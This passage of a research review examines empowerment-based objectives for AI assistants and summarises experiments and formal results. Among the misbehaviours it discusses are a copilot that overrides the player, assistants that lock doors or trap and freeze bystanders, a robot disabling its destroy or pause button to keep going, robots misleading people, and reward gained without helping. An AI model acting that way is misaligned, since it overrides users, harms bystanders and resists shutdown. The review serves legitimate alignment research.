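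They don't settle how to weigh the three measures against one another. A strict ranking with human empowerment first would leave the other two with almost no influence, since a robot can nearly always find some way to raise human empowerment slightly. In a computer game that used a weighted sum of the measures, a companion character first saved itself, though this meant a minor injury to the player, and then killed the enemies threatening them both. This breaks the order of Asimov's laws, but the player may well have preferred a living companion to an extra point of health.

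The robot also needs to know what the person can sense and do, and how far ahead to look. Salge and Polani point out that a robot that looks only a short way ahead might stop a bullet but would miss the benefit of present restrictions that prevent later damage, such as environmental laws.

### Moving blocks out of the way

Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, turned the proposal into a training method and tested it with real users. Their assistant's reward is

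$$R(s_a, s_h) = R_{\text{original}}(s_a, s_h) + c\,\mathcal{E}_{\text{human}}(s_h)$$

where $s_a$ and $s_h$ are the states of the assistant and the person, and $c$ sets the weight on the person's empowerment. The original reward covers anything the assistant should do whatever the person wants, such as avoiding collisions.

In their first experiment, a simulated person in a grid headed straight for a goal that the assistant couldn't see. The person was trapped by blocks that only the assistant could move. To estimate the person's empowerment, the assistant simulated 1,000 random sequences of moves, counted the different arrangements that resulted, and took the logarithm of that count. Du and colleagues compared this assistant with one that inferred the goal from the person's movements. The table gives success rates over 100 trials, with the average number of steps in successful trials in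 brackets.

| Assistant | Person trapped in a corner | Person trapped in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates | 100% (4.35) | 100% (2.57) |
| Infers the goal, but the true one isn't a candidate | 92% (4.51) | 55% (3.30) |
| Infers the goal from every square | 90% (4.35) | 50% (2.27) |
| Maximises empowerment | 100% (5.24) | 100% (4.80) |
| Knows the goal | 100% (4.10) | 100% (1.91) |

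Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence about where they wanted to go, and neither did anything useful again. The empowerment assistant never got stuck like this, but the person took nearly twice as long to leave the centre with it as with a goal-inference assistant that had a short list of possible goals including the right one. Du and colleagues conclude that inferring the goal is better when such a list is available.

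### A copilot for a lunar lander

Calculating empowerment was too slow for an assistant that had to learn while somebody was using it. Du and colleagues replaced it with a rougher measure, the variance of the end positions after a few simulated sequences of random actions. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, whereas empowerment measures how many the person can choose between. A person who can reach only −10 and 10 on a line has 1 bit of empowerment and a variance of 100, while a person who can reach −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 has 2.32 bits and a variance of 2. Variance also increases when outcomes differ by chance rather than through the person's choices. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute assumes little noise, at about the same level everywhere.

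One experiment used Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to set a spacecraft down between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player, but it saw only the player's last 20 inputs and not the flags. It received a reward for successful landings, and one version also received a bonus that increased with the variance of the lander's possible positions.

The researchers first paired the copilots with simulated pilots, each with a different fault. These are the percentages of successful landings:

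| Simulated pilot | No copilot | Copilot without bonus | Copilot with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0 | 5.9 | 9.7 |
| Often repeats its last action | 11.9 | 38.4 | 37.3 |
| Takes a wrong action 30% of the time | 11.6 | 8.5 | 30.7 |
| Steers sideways only | 0 | 2.8 | 10.8 |

Some of the improvement may come from tuning, since the researchers tried bonus weights from 0.00001 to 10 and kept the best, 0.001.

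The user study is stronger evidence, because it used that weight without further adjustment. Twenty people played 50 games with each copilot, in varying order and without knowing how the copilots differed. They landed successfully 33% of the time with the bonus and 17% without it, a highly significant difference. They also agreed more strongly that the copilot with the bonus made parts of the task easier. They rated it higher on whether they had enough control (4.7 out of 7, compared with 3.6), but this difference wasn't significant after a correction for the number of questions, so the study didn't establish that they felt more in control. Players said that this copilot steadied the lander but somewhat reduced their control of the side thrusters.

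### Learning what a person's actions change

Random simulations become less informative as the world gets more complicated, because few random sequences of actions look like anything a person would do. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, use effective empowerment instead, which counts only the influence that the person's actual behaviour has. The assistant maximises

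$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, I(a^H_t;\, s^+ \mid s_t)\Big]$$

where $a^H_t$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is the state after a random delay. An open door that the person would never use adds nothing to this total.

The assistant estimates the information by contrastive learning, which means training networks to tell real futures from unrelated ones, as EELMA later did for language-model agents. One network, $\phi$, sees the actions of both the person and the assistant. Another, $\phi'$, sees only the assistant's. A third, $\psi$, represents the future state. The assistant's reward is

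$$r = \big[\phi(s, a^R, a^H) - \phi'(s, a^R)\big]^{\top} \psi(s^+)$$

where $a^R$ is the assistant's action. Apart from a constant, a well-trained $r$ is the logarithm of how much more likely the future was given what the person did. If the person's action made it twice as likely, the assistant earns 1 bit.

Myers and colleagues also prove a link between empowerment and what people want. If $J$ is the average reward that a person gets over many possible goals, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose better actions, then

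$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\,J$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is the total above. For a given $\beta$, quadrupling the person's empowerment doubles the reward that the theorem guarantees. The theorem requires a discount factor close enough to 1, goals spread evenly over all the states, and a person who can eventually reach any state. Since it guarantees only a minimum for the average, a person with one particular goal could still end up worse off.

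In Du and colleagues' grid with two blocks, the new method learned more slowly than the old one but eventually did about as well. With more blocks, up to ten, it did much better than the old method, which did worse than an assistant that moved at random. Myers and colleagues then tested the new method in Overcooked, a cooperative game in which two cooks prepare soup. A program trained to imitate human players took the person's part. The table shows the average reward in three kitchens.

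| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferred reward | Variance of end states | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method did best in every kitchen, earning between 21% and 40% more than the random assistant. But the competition was weak, since neither of the other trained assistants clearly beat the random one in any kitchen, and both did far worse than it in the cramped room.

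Unlike an assistant whose only goal is to make soup, this one tended to wait in the ring-shaped kitchen until the person put an onion in an empty pot, and then add another to the same pot, even though a different pot was nearly full.

Myers and colleagues didn't test the method with real people, and it requires the assistant to observe the person's actions. They warn that an assistant able to restrict what it observes might earn reward without helping, and that reversing the sign of the objective would produce an agent that disempowers people.

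### Leaving the decisions to the person

Programmers who use AI assistants often accept a long suggestion and then have to fix the part where the assistant guessed their intention wrongly. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers et al., 2025) trains an assistant to write only the text it could have predicted and then stop, so that the person makes the next real choice.

They derive this from effective empowerment. Let $\ell_{1:n}$ be the program so far, $\ell^H_{n+1}$ the next token that the person writes, and $\ell^+$ the text at some later time. The person's influence over the later text can't exceed the uncertainty about what they will write next:

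$$I(\ell^H_{n+1};\, \ell^+ \mid \ell_{1:n}) \;\le\; H(\ell^H_{n+1} \mid \ell_{1:n})$$

If the next token is obvious, this uncertainty is close to 0, so the person exerts almost no influence by typing it. The assistant may as well type it for them. Nobody knows the exact probabilities of what a person will write, so Ellis and colleagues use a language model's probability, $\hat\pi$, for the text that the person did write. From each example in the training data, they take the longest continuation, of $i$ tokens, for which

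$$-\log_2 \hat\pi(\ell_{n+1:n+i} \mid \ell_{1:n}) < \eta$$

and train the assistant to produce it. At $\eta = 0.32$, the continuation as a whole must have a probability above 80%. Suppose the next four tokens have probabilities of 0.99, 0.95, 0.90 and 0.50. The first three together have a probability of 0.85 and the first four only 0.42, so the training example stops after the third.

The inequality implies that predictable text gives the person little influence, but unpredictable text may also give them little. For example, a variable's name may be hard to guess but make no difference to the program, and the assistant will still leave the person to choose it.

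Effective empowerment can also be low for a choice that matters a great deal to a few people. Suppose 99 users in 100 confirm a deletion and one cancels. The uncertainty is only 0.08 bits, so by this measure the assistant should confirm for everyone. By the original measure, which takes the maximum over ways of acting, everyone who sees the question has 1 bit of empowerment. The difference matters little while people can reject a suggestion. It would matter more if agents carried out predictable actions automatically, which Ellis and colleagues suggest as a next step.

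They tested the method on 554 competitive programming problems. One language model, which had also written the training examples, acted as the programmer, and a smaller one acted as the assistant. They compared the method with alternatives, including untrained assistants and assistants trained to write a fixed or random number of tokens. The table shows the share of problems for which the finished program passed every test.

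| Programmer | Assistant | Trained to empower | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | 17.6% | 7.0% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 8B | 17.8% | 10.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 14B | 17.0% | 10.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.1 8B | 28.2% | 17.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 8B | 21.8% | 19.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3 14B | 24.9% | 17.4% |

The method won in all six pairings, although its lead in the fifth was only about one standard error. Ellis and colleagues didn't report how the programmer models performed without an assistant, so the results show which assistant was best but not whether any of them helped.

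They also ran a study with 18 people. Each person spent 25 minutes on a Python problem without help, then 15 minutes on the same problem with each of two assistants: the empowerment assistant and an untrained model limited to 20 tokens per suggestion. Neither the participants nor the researchers knew which assistant was which.

Fourteen of the 18 participants said they would rather use the empowerment assistant ($p = 0.015$, which matches a one-sided test). Eleven found its suggestions more relevant, a split that could easily be due to chance. It made about 208 suggestions per person, compared with 333 from the other assistant, and its suggestions were about half as long. People accepted 8.1% of them, compared with 6.2% for the other assistant, and afterwards deleted 26% fewer characters per accepted suggestion.

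So people preferred an assistant that interrupted less and wrote less, but it is less clear that they preferred it because it left the decisions to them. They might have liked an assistant trained to make short suggestions of a fixed length just as much, but the study didn't include one. For this study the researchers also set $\eta$ to 4, which admits continuations with a probability as low as 1 in 16, although the original idea was for the assistant to write only the obvious text. They didn't report whether either assistant helped people finish the problem.

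### Is empowering people nearly enough?

These methods help with small tasks. Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argues more broadly that an advanced AI that maximised people's empowerment would be nearly aligned with human values, without having to learn most of them.

Cannell's argument starts from instrumental convergence, the idea that almost any long-term goal calls for health, knowledge, wealth and influence. If this is right, an AI that gives people these things serves their goals whatever they are, and still does if the goals change. An AI that instead learned a detailed list of today's values might get some of them wrong or fix them in place forever. Cannell adds that a selfish AI would need a good estimate of its own empowerment and a good model of other agents. An altruistic AI could use the same methods to maximise somebody else's empowerment, so he thinks most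 technical objections to the altruistic design apply equally to the selfish one.

Critics reply that people want things other than power for their own sake, such as having fun and not suffering. Cannell answers that evolution gave us curiosity, playfulness and a desire for status because they tended to empower our ancestors. That may explain where the desires came from, but it doesn't make what we desire only a means to power. A child who plays because it is fun isn't trying to become more powerful, and an AI that cared only about the child's power would replace play with any more efficient form of training it found. Cannell accepts part of this, and suggests that an AI use learned values for people's short-term wants and empowerment for the long term.

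Some critics fear that the AI would change people instead of serving them, because the easiest person to empower is one who wants only power and never gives any up for something else. Cannell replies that a very capable AI would gain more by acquiring resources for people itself than by manipulating them, and that it would have to preserve their identity for their empowerment to mean anything. He concedes that it might try to make them more patient. His first reply fails wherever people can be persuaded with little effort.

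Control measured in bits may also be useless to the person who has it. An AI could seat somebody at a keyboard, scramble whatever they type, and let the result decide the fate of the world. Ten keystrokes with two choices each could select any of 1,024 futures, which is 10 bits of empowerment, but the person would not know which future they were choosing. To avoid this, the designer could count only the effects that the person can predict, but the AI could then raise its score by lying, for example by telling somebody in a locked room that a disconnected lever opens the door.

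### Giving options up

The objection most relevant to the experiments is that people often want to make commitments that reduce their options. For example, a tourist may board a submarine that they can't leave for hours, or a protester may have someone tie them to a tree. Myers and colleagues themselves point out that a couple who have a child can travel to fewer places on holiday, but that nobody wants an assistant that stops people from having children.

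Cannell thinks that most such cases trade one kind of power for another. The tourist spends money and comes home with knowledge and a story that friends will enjoy. He grants that an expensive meal eaten alone is an exception. Critics also asked what the AI would do if someone calmly decided to die after a very long and full life. Cannell answers that any properly aligned AI would prevent suicide. He gives the example of someone made suicidal by a brain injury, whose earlier self would have wanted protection. The example is persuasive about sudden illness, but it doesn't cover a settled decision by someone who isn't ill in this way.

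Both sides have argued over the lunar lander experiment. Critics cite it as evidence that an assistant can empower a person too much, and the paper supports them. Du and colleagues write that a copilot with too large a weight on the bonus usually overrules the player and just hovers, and that it can prevent landing altogether. But they report this in two brief remarks, without saying at what weight it began or how often it happened.

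Cannell attributes the hovering to a badly chosen setting in a very short game. With limited fuel and years of work to do on the ground, he says, landing safely would keep the most options open. He cites grid-world experiments by Tim Franzmeyer and colleagues, which give his view some support. Their assistant blocked its partner from entering a narrow tunnel when its horizon was short, because the partner would have few options inside. When the horizon was longer, the assistant stepped aside and the partner reached the reward at the far end.

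A better reason to doubt the critics' evidence is that the copilot's bonus measured where random thrusts could take the lander, rather than where the pilot could take it. Overriding the pilot therefore didn't reduce the bonus. A correct measure would have given the pilot 0 bits of empowerment if the copilot ignored every input, so the copilot would have had a reason to give back the controls.

A correct measure doesn't remove the problem. Suppose the person in the hall wants the prize in A, and every door still locks behind whoever enters. The assistant earns 1 if the person gets the prize, plus $c$ per bit of the person's empowerment on every step. If it leaves all the doors open, the person walks into A and the assistant earns only 1. If it locks A, the person stays in the hall and can still wait or enter B or C, so they keep 1.58 bits forever, which earns the assistant $15.8c$. Once $c$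 is above 0.063, the assistant locks A, the only door the person wants to use, and can leave B and C open because the person won't go through them.

Looking further ahead doesn't help here, because nothing lies beyond A. As with the agent that hoarded its own options, more patience only lowers the weight at which the assistant locks the door. Cannell's argument assumes that the plan that serves a person's long-term goals is also the plan that maximises their options. The results on instrumental convergence don't imply this. In the hall with random rewards, going into a room and staying there best serves three quarters of goals. His argument is much stronger for reversible choices, because people lose little power by making them.

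Effective empowerment avoids this failure, because options the person never uses don't count. But it rewards choosing, so it can favour making people repeat a choice. Suppose the person picks a room at random whenever they're in the hall, and the assistant counts only their influence on the next state. If they enter a room and stay, the assistant earns 1.58 bits once. If the assistant carries them back to the hall each time, it earns 1.58 bits on every second step, for a discounted total of 8.3.

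Du and colleagues suggest combining empowerment with goal inference. An assistant could increase a person's options while it doesn't know what they want, then help them pursue a goal once they have chosen one. In their grid world, this would have helped the person waiting beside a blocked goal, since raising the person's empowerment would mean moving the block. But to recognise that someone has chosen a goal, the assistant has to infer, at least roughly, what the goal is, and it can make the same mistakes that led researchers to try empowerment.

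## How should the power of several people be measured and weighed?

An assistant that knows exactly what one person wants can still harm others, and so can one that only tries to increase that person's options. The experiments on human empowerment described so far each involved one person, but homes and hospitals have more. For example, a robot that helps a nurse shares corridors with patients, visitors and other staff.

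### Blocking the corridor

*When Empowerment Disempowers* (Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces Disempower-Grid, a set of small grid worlds for studying this problem. Each contains an assistant, a user it is supposed to help and a bystander. The user and the bystander are simulated people who take the shortest path to a goal square. Both can stand on the same goal at once, so they don't compete, but they can't walk through each other. Only the assistant can move boxes.

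In one grid, the user started boxed into a corner. The assistant learned to push a box aside, which blocked the hallway and shut the bystander in. It could have helped the user just as much by stepping out of the way, and it could have pulled the box back afterwards, but it did neither because its reward depended only on the user. The same thing happened when the researchers replaced empowerment with measures that need less computation, including Du and colleagues' variance measure and a count of reachable states. An assistant that could push boxes but not pull them helped the user less yet harmed the bystander about as much, so limiting what an assistant can do isn't a reliable safeguard.

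Yang and colleagues define disempowerment by comparison with an assistant that acts at random. If $J_B(\pi)$ is the bystander's expected empowerment over time when the assistant follows policy $\pi$, the assistant disempowers the bystander when

$$J_B(\pi_{\text{random}}) - J_B(\pi) > 0$$

One estimate of a person's empowerment is how much their next action helps predict where they will be some steps later, if everyone moves at random in between. A bystander counts as disempowered only if they have less empowerment than they would with an assistant that acts at random. This test is lenient because a random assistant sometimes blocks a corridor too. A bystander could therefore be worse off than with no assistant and still not count as disempowered.

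The first grids were designed by hand, and each had a bottleneck. The 2026 revision, retitled *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, used 400 generated layouts, 100 under each of four conditions. Depending on what the assistants could do, they disempowered the bystander in 27–56% of layouts when they maximised the user's empowerment and in 49–96% when they pursued the user's goal. The assistants pursuing the user's goal were told what it was, so the harm didn't come from misreading the user.

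The two groups differed when the assistant could freeze the bystander, probably because an assistant that serves a known goal loses almost nothing by freezing people. A frozen bystander can't wander into the user's path, and it doesn't matter if they block routes the user won't take. For an assistant that maximises the user's empowerment, every route matters, and a bystander frozen in a corridor cuts the user off from everything beyond it. The random assistant also freezes the bystander now and then, which makes an assistant that seldom does so look better by comparison. But an assistant that maximises empowerment may still freeze people. In one of the hand-designed grids, it froze the bystander more and more often as it trained, and the user's empowerment rose at the same time.

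The percentages depend on how the researchers generated the layouts. Their program looks for a spot where it can trap the user, puts boxes around it, and places any other boxes away from the bystander's path. The user therefore needs boxes moved, and the bystander starts with a lot of freedom to lose. The results show that the harm can occur without a hand-built trap, but not how often it would occur in a real home.

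Yang and colleagues also prove a condition under which the assistant is certain to disempower the bystander. Suppose some actions, such as closing off a corridor, increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's by at least $\delta$ each time. If the assistant takes such actions $\eta$ more times than the random assistant would, and everything else it does increases the bystander's empowerment by at most $\epsilon$, then it disempowers the bystander whenever $\eta\delta > \epsilon$. The condition has limited use for prediction, since applying it requires knowing how often the assistant will take such actions.

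The obvious remedy is joint empowerment, which rewards the assistant for the user's empowerment plus the bystander's. The researchers tried it on 110 versions of the hallway grid, varying the positions of the key and the goal. The original assistant had disempowered the bystander in 106 of them, all but the four with the goal in the hallway. With joint empowerment, the bystander gained empowerment in 52% of those 106, and its empowerment did not change significantly in the rest. The bystander also earned more reward, but the user earned less. Whether that makes it a worse assistant depends on whose interests it should serve, which the researchers leave open. They also doubt that the method would work with many bystanders, because the assistant has to know what actions each of them can take.

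Another drawback of adding up bits is that the total can rise even when one person loses all choice. Suppose a user and a bystander can each reach two rooms, so they have 1 bit each. If an assistant opens six more rooms to the user and leaves the bystander with only one, the user has 3 bits and the bystander has 0, so the total rises from 2 bits to 3.

### From one goal to a person's power

Jobst Heitzig and Ram Potham have designed a way to total people's power that doesn't allow this exchange. They presented a first version in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) and reworked it in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026). They measure power by what people can achieve instead of by how much information their actions carry.

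The robot starts with a list of goals that a person might have, each of which is a set of states the person might want the world to be in. It never guesses which goal the person really has, but it does need a model of how they would behave if they had each one. The person's goal-attainment capability for goal $g$ in state $s$ is

$$C_g(s) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma_h\, \mathbb{E}[C_g(s')] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

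and 0 if the world ends before they attain it. This is the probability that they will attain the goal, discounted by $\gamma_h$ for every step it takes. It resembles the reachability used in side-effect penalties, except that reachability assumes the best possible policy, while capability allows for the person's mistakes.

Individual power combines the capabilities for all the goals:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_g C_g(s)^{\zeta}$$

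Heitzig and Potham derive this shape from axioms:

- How two situations compare doesn't depend on a goal that is equally attainable in both, and adding an unattainable goal changes nothing. Together with continuity and equal treatment of all goals, this requires a sum.
- Moving capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one increases power, which requires a curve that gets steeper.
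- Delaying every goal equally doesn't change which of two situations offers more power. This makes the curve a power of $C_g$, with $\zeta$ above 1.
- A person's power over two unrelated matters adds up, which requires a logarithm.

Their axioms for capability itself leave more freedom, and they say they chose the simplest formula that fits. They set $\zeta$ to 2 for symmetry. A person who can bring about any of $k$ outcomes for certain has $\log_2 k$ bits. If chance picks one of the $k$ outcomes whatever the person does, $\zeta = 2$ gives them $-\log_2 k$ bits.

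If a person in the hall with three rooms might want to be in any of the four places, and $\gamma_h = 0.9$, their capability is 1 for the hall and 0.9 for each room. The sum of squares is $1 + 3 \times 0.81 = 3.43$, so their power is $\log_2 3.43 \approx 1.78$ bits. Once a door has locked behind them, their power is 0. Reliability affects power strongly. Two goals that a person can attain for certain give 1 bit, but four goals with a 50% chance each give 0 bits, since $4 \times 0.25 = 1$ and $\log_2 1 = 0$.

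The measure weights all goals equally, so it counts near-duplicates, such as a red car and a blue car, as separate goals. Economists who measured freedom by counting options had the same problem. Heitzig and Potham recognise this and suggest treating every state as a goal, but the result then depends on how finely the robot's model divides the world.

### Protecting the last choice

To combine the power of different people, Heitzig and Potham use

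$$P(s) = -\log_2 \sum_h 2^{-\xi I_h(s)}$$

where $I_h$ is the power of person $h$ and $\xi$ sets how much inequality matters. The axioms again include independence and equal treatment, this time of people. Another says that adding an all-powerful person to the population doesn't change the total, so a robot can't improve its score much by making the strong stronger. The exponential form then follows from either of two further requirements. One is that shifting power from a stronger person to a weaker one increases the total. The other is that some losses to one person are too large for any gain to an equally powerful person to outweigh.

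With $\xi = 1$ and no discounting, a person who can reach $k$ rooms for certain contributes $1/k$ to the sum. Here is how the formula ranks some ways of opening rooms to two people:

| Rooms for the user | Rooms for the bystander | Sum of bits | $P$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2 | 3.00 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 3 | 3.17 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 1 | 3.00 | −0.17 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 9.97 | −0.001 |

A bystander with a single room contributes 1 to the sum, as much as two people with two rooms each contribute together. No number of rooms for the user can offset the bystander's contribution. The formula is less strict when people have many options. According to Heitzig and Potham, a robot may then take one option from a person if it gives two more to someone who has equally many, or five more to someone who has twice as many.

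However, this protection weakens as more people stand to gain. Suppose three people have two rooms each, so the sum is 1.5. If the robot takes a room from one of them and gives the other two five rooms each, the sum falls to $1 + 1/5 + 1/5 = 1.4$ and the total power rises. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain to $k$ others who also start with two options can outweigh the loss of one person's last choice between two options, provided that $k \le 2^{\xi} - 1$. At $\xi = 1$, the value they chose in 2025, this guarantee holds against gains to only one other person. Extending it to gains by a thousand others takes a $\xi$ of about 10, and to gains by everyone else on Earth about 33. At such values the total depends almost entirely on the least powerful people, and a robot would pass up enormous benefits to everyone else to improve their position slightly. Heitzig and Potham accept that their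 aversion to inequality may seem extreme, and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights.

The robot's objective also covers the future:

$$L(s_t) = -\log_2 \mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{k \ge 0} \gamma_r^{k}\, 2^{-\eta P(s_{t+k})}\Big)^{\rho}\Big]$$

Here $\gamma_r$ is the robot's own discount factor, $\eta$ makes the robot prefer power that stays steady over time, and $\rho$ makes it avoid uncertainty. Heitzig and Potham chose these preferences deliberately, since the axioms also allow forms without them. The robot takes actions with a higher $L$ more often but doesn't always take the one with the highest $L$, because the formula almost certainly misses some aspects of power, and an agent that fully maximised it might exploit the gaps.

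### What such a robot would do

Heitzig and Potham prove several results about very simple situations with one robot and one person. In one of them, the robot decides how many options to offer. Someone who makes mistakes chooses less accurately from a long list, so the best length is roughly

$$k \approx \frac{e^{\beta_h} - 1}{\zeta - 1}$$

where $\beta_h$ measures how reliably the person chooses. At $\beta_h = 2$ and $\zeta = 2$, the best number is six. The person then picks what they want 60% of the time and has 1.09 bits of power, compared with 0.63 bits from two options and 0.65 from twenty. A robot that maximised empowerment would offer as many as it could.

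A second result is that a robot can increase a person's capability by asking them to confirm orders that might be mistakes. Suppose the person gives the wrong order 10% of the time and $\gamma_h$ is 0.99. Their capability for either goal is 0.89 if the robot obeys at once and 0.96 if it asks for confirmation once. Asking a second time lowers it slightly because of the delay and the chance that the person fails to confirm a correct order. If the person is perfectly rational, a robot also provably does at least as well by publicly committing to what it was going to do anyway, because people can plan better when they know how it will react.

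The confirmation result assumes that the robot's objective counts only the person's present power. If the objective also counts future power, the robot can fail in the same way as assistants rewarded for empowerment. Suppose the robot can permanently lock any of the three doors while the person is in the hall. Let $\eta$, $\xi$ and $\rho$ be 1, let both discount factors be 0.9, and let the person be equally likely on each step to want the hall or any of the rooms. Someone who wants a locked room waits in the hall. The robot tries to minimize the expected value inside the formula for $L$. That value is 9.09 if all the doors are open, 8.88 if one is locked, 8.62 if two are locked and 10 if all three are, so the robot does best by locking two doors. Locking two helps because a person who enters a room has no power from then on, and the locks make entering a room less likely.

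The off-switch result is also less reassuring than it looks. A robot with a pause button and a destroy button will usually disable the destroy button, since being destroyed would end its help for good. It will leave the pause button working unless it expects people to press it too often or thinks its help is too valuable. In one example, the person has 100 bits of power with the robot's help and 90 without, and the robot keeps the pause button only if it expects someone to press it on fewer than about one step in eleven. By the approximation in the proof, a robot that believed it was adding 100 bits would disable the button if it expected a pause more than about once in a hundred steps. People particularly need to be able to pause a robot that overrates its own usefulness, and this objective makes such a robot more likely to disable its pause button.

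Other predictions rest on informal argument. Heitzig and Potham expect the robot to follow social norms, divide resources fairly evenly, and withhold dangerous tools from people likely to hurt themselves or others. They also expect some behaviour that designers may not want. The robot might make discoveries that only it can understand and so gain more power than the people it serves. It might also mislead people about one another if false beliefs would help them coordinate better than true ones.

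The only experiment tested very little of this. Heitzig and Potham trained a robot in a small grid with one simulated person, whose way was blocked by a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and moved aside, though it had no information about where the person wanted to go. Because there was only one person, the part of the formula that weighs people against each other had no effect.

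### Influence, revelation and attainment

Empowerment and individual power are both measured in bits, but they can give completely different results. In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026), Jaime Ruiz-Serra, Tomáš Gavenčiak and Heitzig work out how the two are related for a single person by placing a third quantity, goal revelation, between them. Goal revelation is the mutual information between the person's goal $G$ and the sequence of states $\tau$ that follows. It measures how much an observer could learn about the person's goal by watching what happened.

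If all $N$ possible goals are equally likely and no sequence of states satisfies two of them, then

$$B \;\le\; I(G; \tau) \;\le\; I(A \to \tau) \;\le\; \mathfrak{E}$$

On the right is empowerment, in a version that lets the person react to events. Next to it is the directed information from the person's actual actions to the states. Empowerment can't be smaller, because it is the maximum over all ways of acting and the person's own way is one of them. Goal revelation comes next, and can't exceed the directed information because a goal affects the world only through what the person does. On the left is a guaranteed minimum that depends on individual power $I$. When $I$ is at least 0,

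$$B = \frac{2^{I}}{N}\, I + \Big(1 - \frac{2^{I}}{N}\Big)\log_2 \frac{N - 2^{I}}{N-1}$$

In the proof, an observer sees which goal came true and guesses that the person wanted it. The more capable the person, the more often this guess is right, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, converts the error rate into a limit on the observer's remaining uncertainty. Suppose a person has two possible goals and would attain either with probability 0.9. With $\zeta = 1$, $2^I$ is 1.8 and $I$ is 0.85, so goal revelation must be at least 0.53 bits. Its true value is 0.9 bits if failures look the same for both goals.

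Greater individual power therefore raises the guaranteed minimum for revelation and empowerment, but not always their actual values. But high empowerment or revelation doesn't guarantee that the person can attain any of their goals. Suppose a person wants to enter one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. An assistant can connect either the doors or a panel of seven switches that nobody cares about. With the panel, the person can flip one switch or none at each step, so there are $8^3 = 512$ possible sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the doors, they can enter any of the four rooms at any of the three steps, or stay out, so there are 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. An assistant that maximises empowerment connects the panel, so the person can't enter any room.

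Revelation can also be misleading. If somebody swaps the controls for the person with two goals and a 0.9 chance of attaining either, trying to enter A leads to B, and trying to enter B leads to A. An observer who knows about the swap can still tell what the person wanted, so revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but capability falls from 0.9 to 0 for both goals. This assumes that the person doesn't adapt. Somebody who noticed the swap could enter A by trying to enter B, and a robot whose model of people included such learning would calculate a higher capability.

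Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments with 50 states each. In every state, the person had eight actions, each with its own random probabilities of leading to five outcomes. The average state had 0.585 bits of empowerment, 0.497 bits of revelation and a guaranteed minimum of 0.274 bits. Empowerment and revelation picked the same best state in 57.8% of environments, and revelation and the guaranteed minimum did in 41.8%. Two unrelated measures would pick the same state out of 50 only 2% of the time, so this agreement is well above chance, although the researchers compare it to a coin flip. Disagreements were usually small, since the state with the highest guaranteed minimum ranked on average above 96% of states for revelation. But these environments favour agreement, because every outcome was something the person might want and nobody had swapped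 the controls. Even so, agreement declined as the researchers added actions and outcomes.

A second guaranteed minimum on revelation is easier to use in practice, because a company could estimate it from records of how people use its system. Let $p$ be how often people get what they were trying to get, and $q$ how often they would get it by chance, which is the average share of possible goals that an outcome satisfies. Revelation is then at least

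$$-p\log_2 q - (1-p)\log_2(1-q) - h(p)$$

where $h(p)$ is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $p$. If people succeed 80% of the time and a typical outcome satisfies two of ten possible goals, this comes to 1.2 bits. A falling figure could warn that users are losing control. The company would need to know what people were trying to do, and to check that $p$ is above $q$, because a system that reliably thwarts its users also gets a positive score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend it only for monitoring, since a system trained to raise the figure would make it unreliable. It also averages over everybody in the records. A system that always serves nine users in ten and never serves the tenth can get the same score as one that fails every user a tenth of the time.
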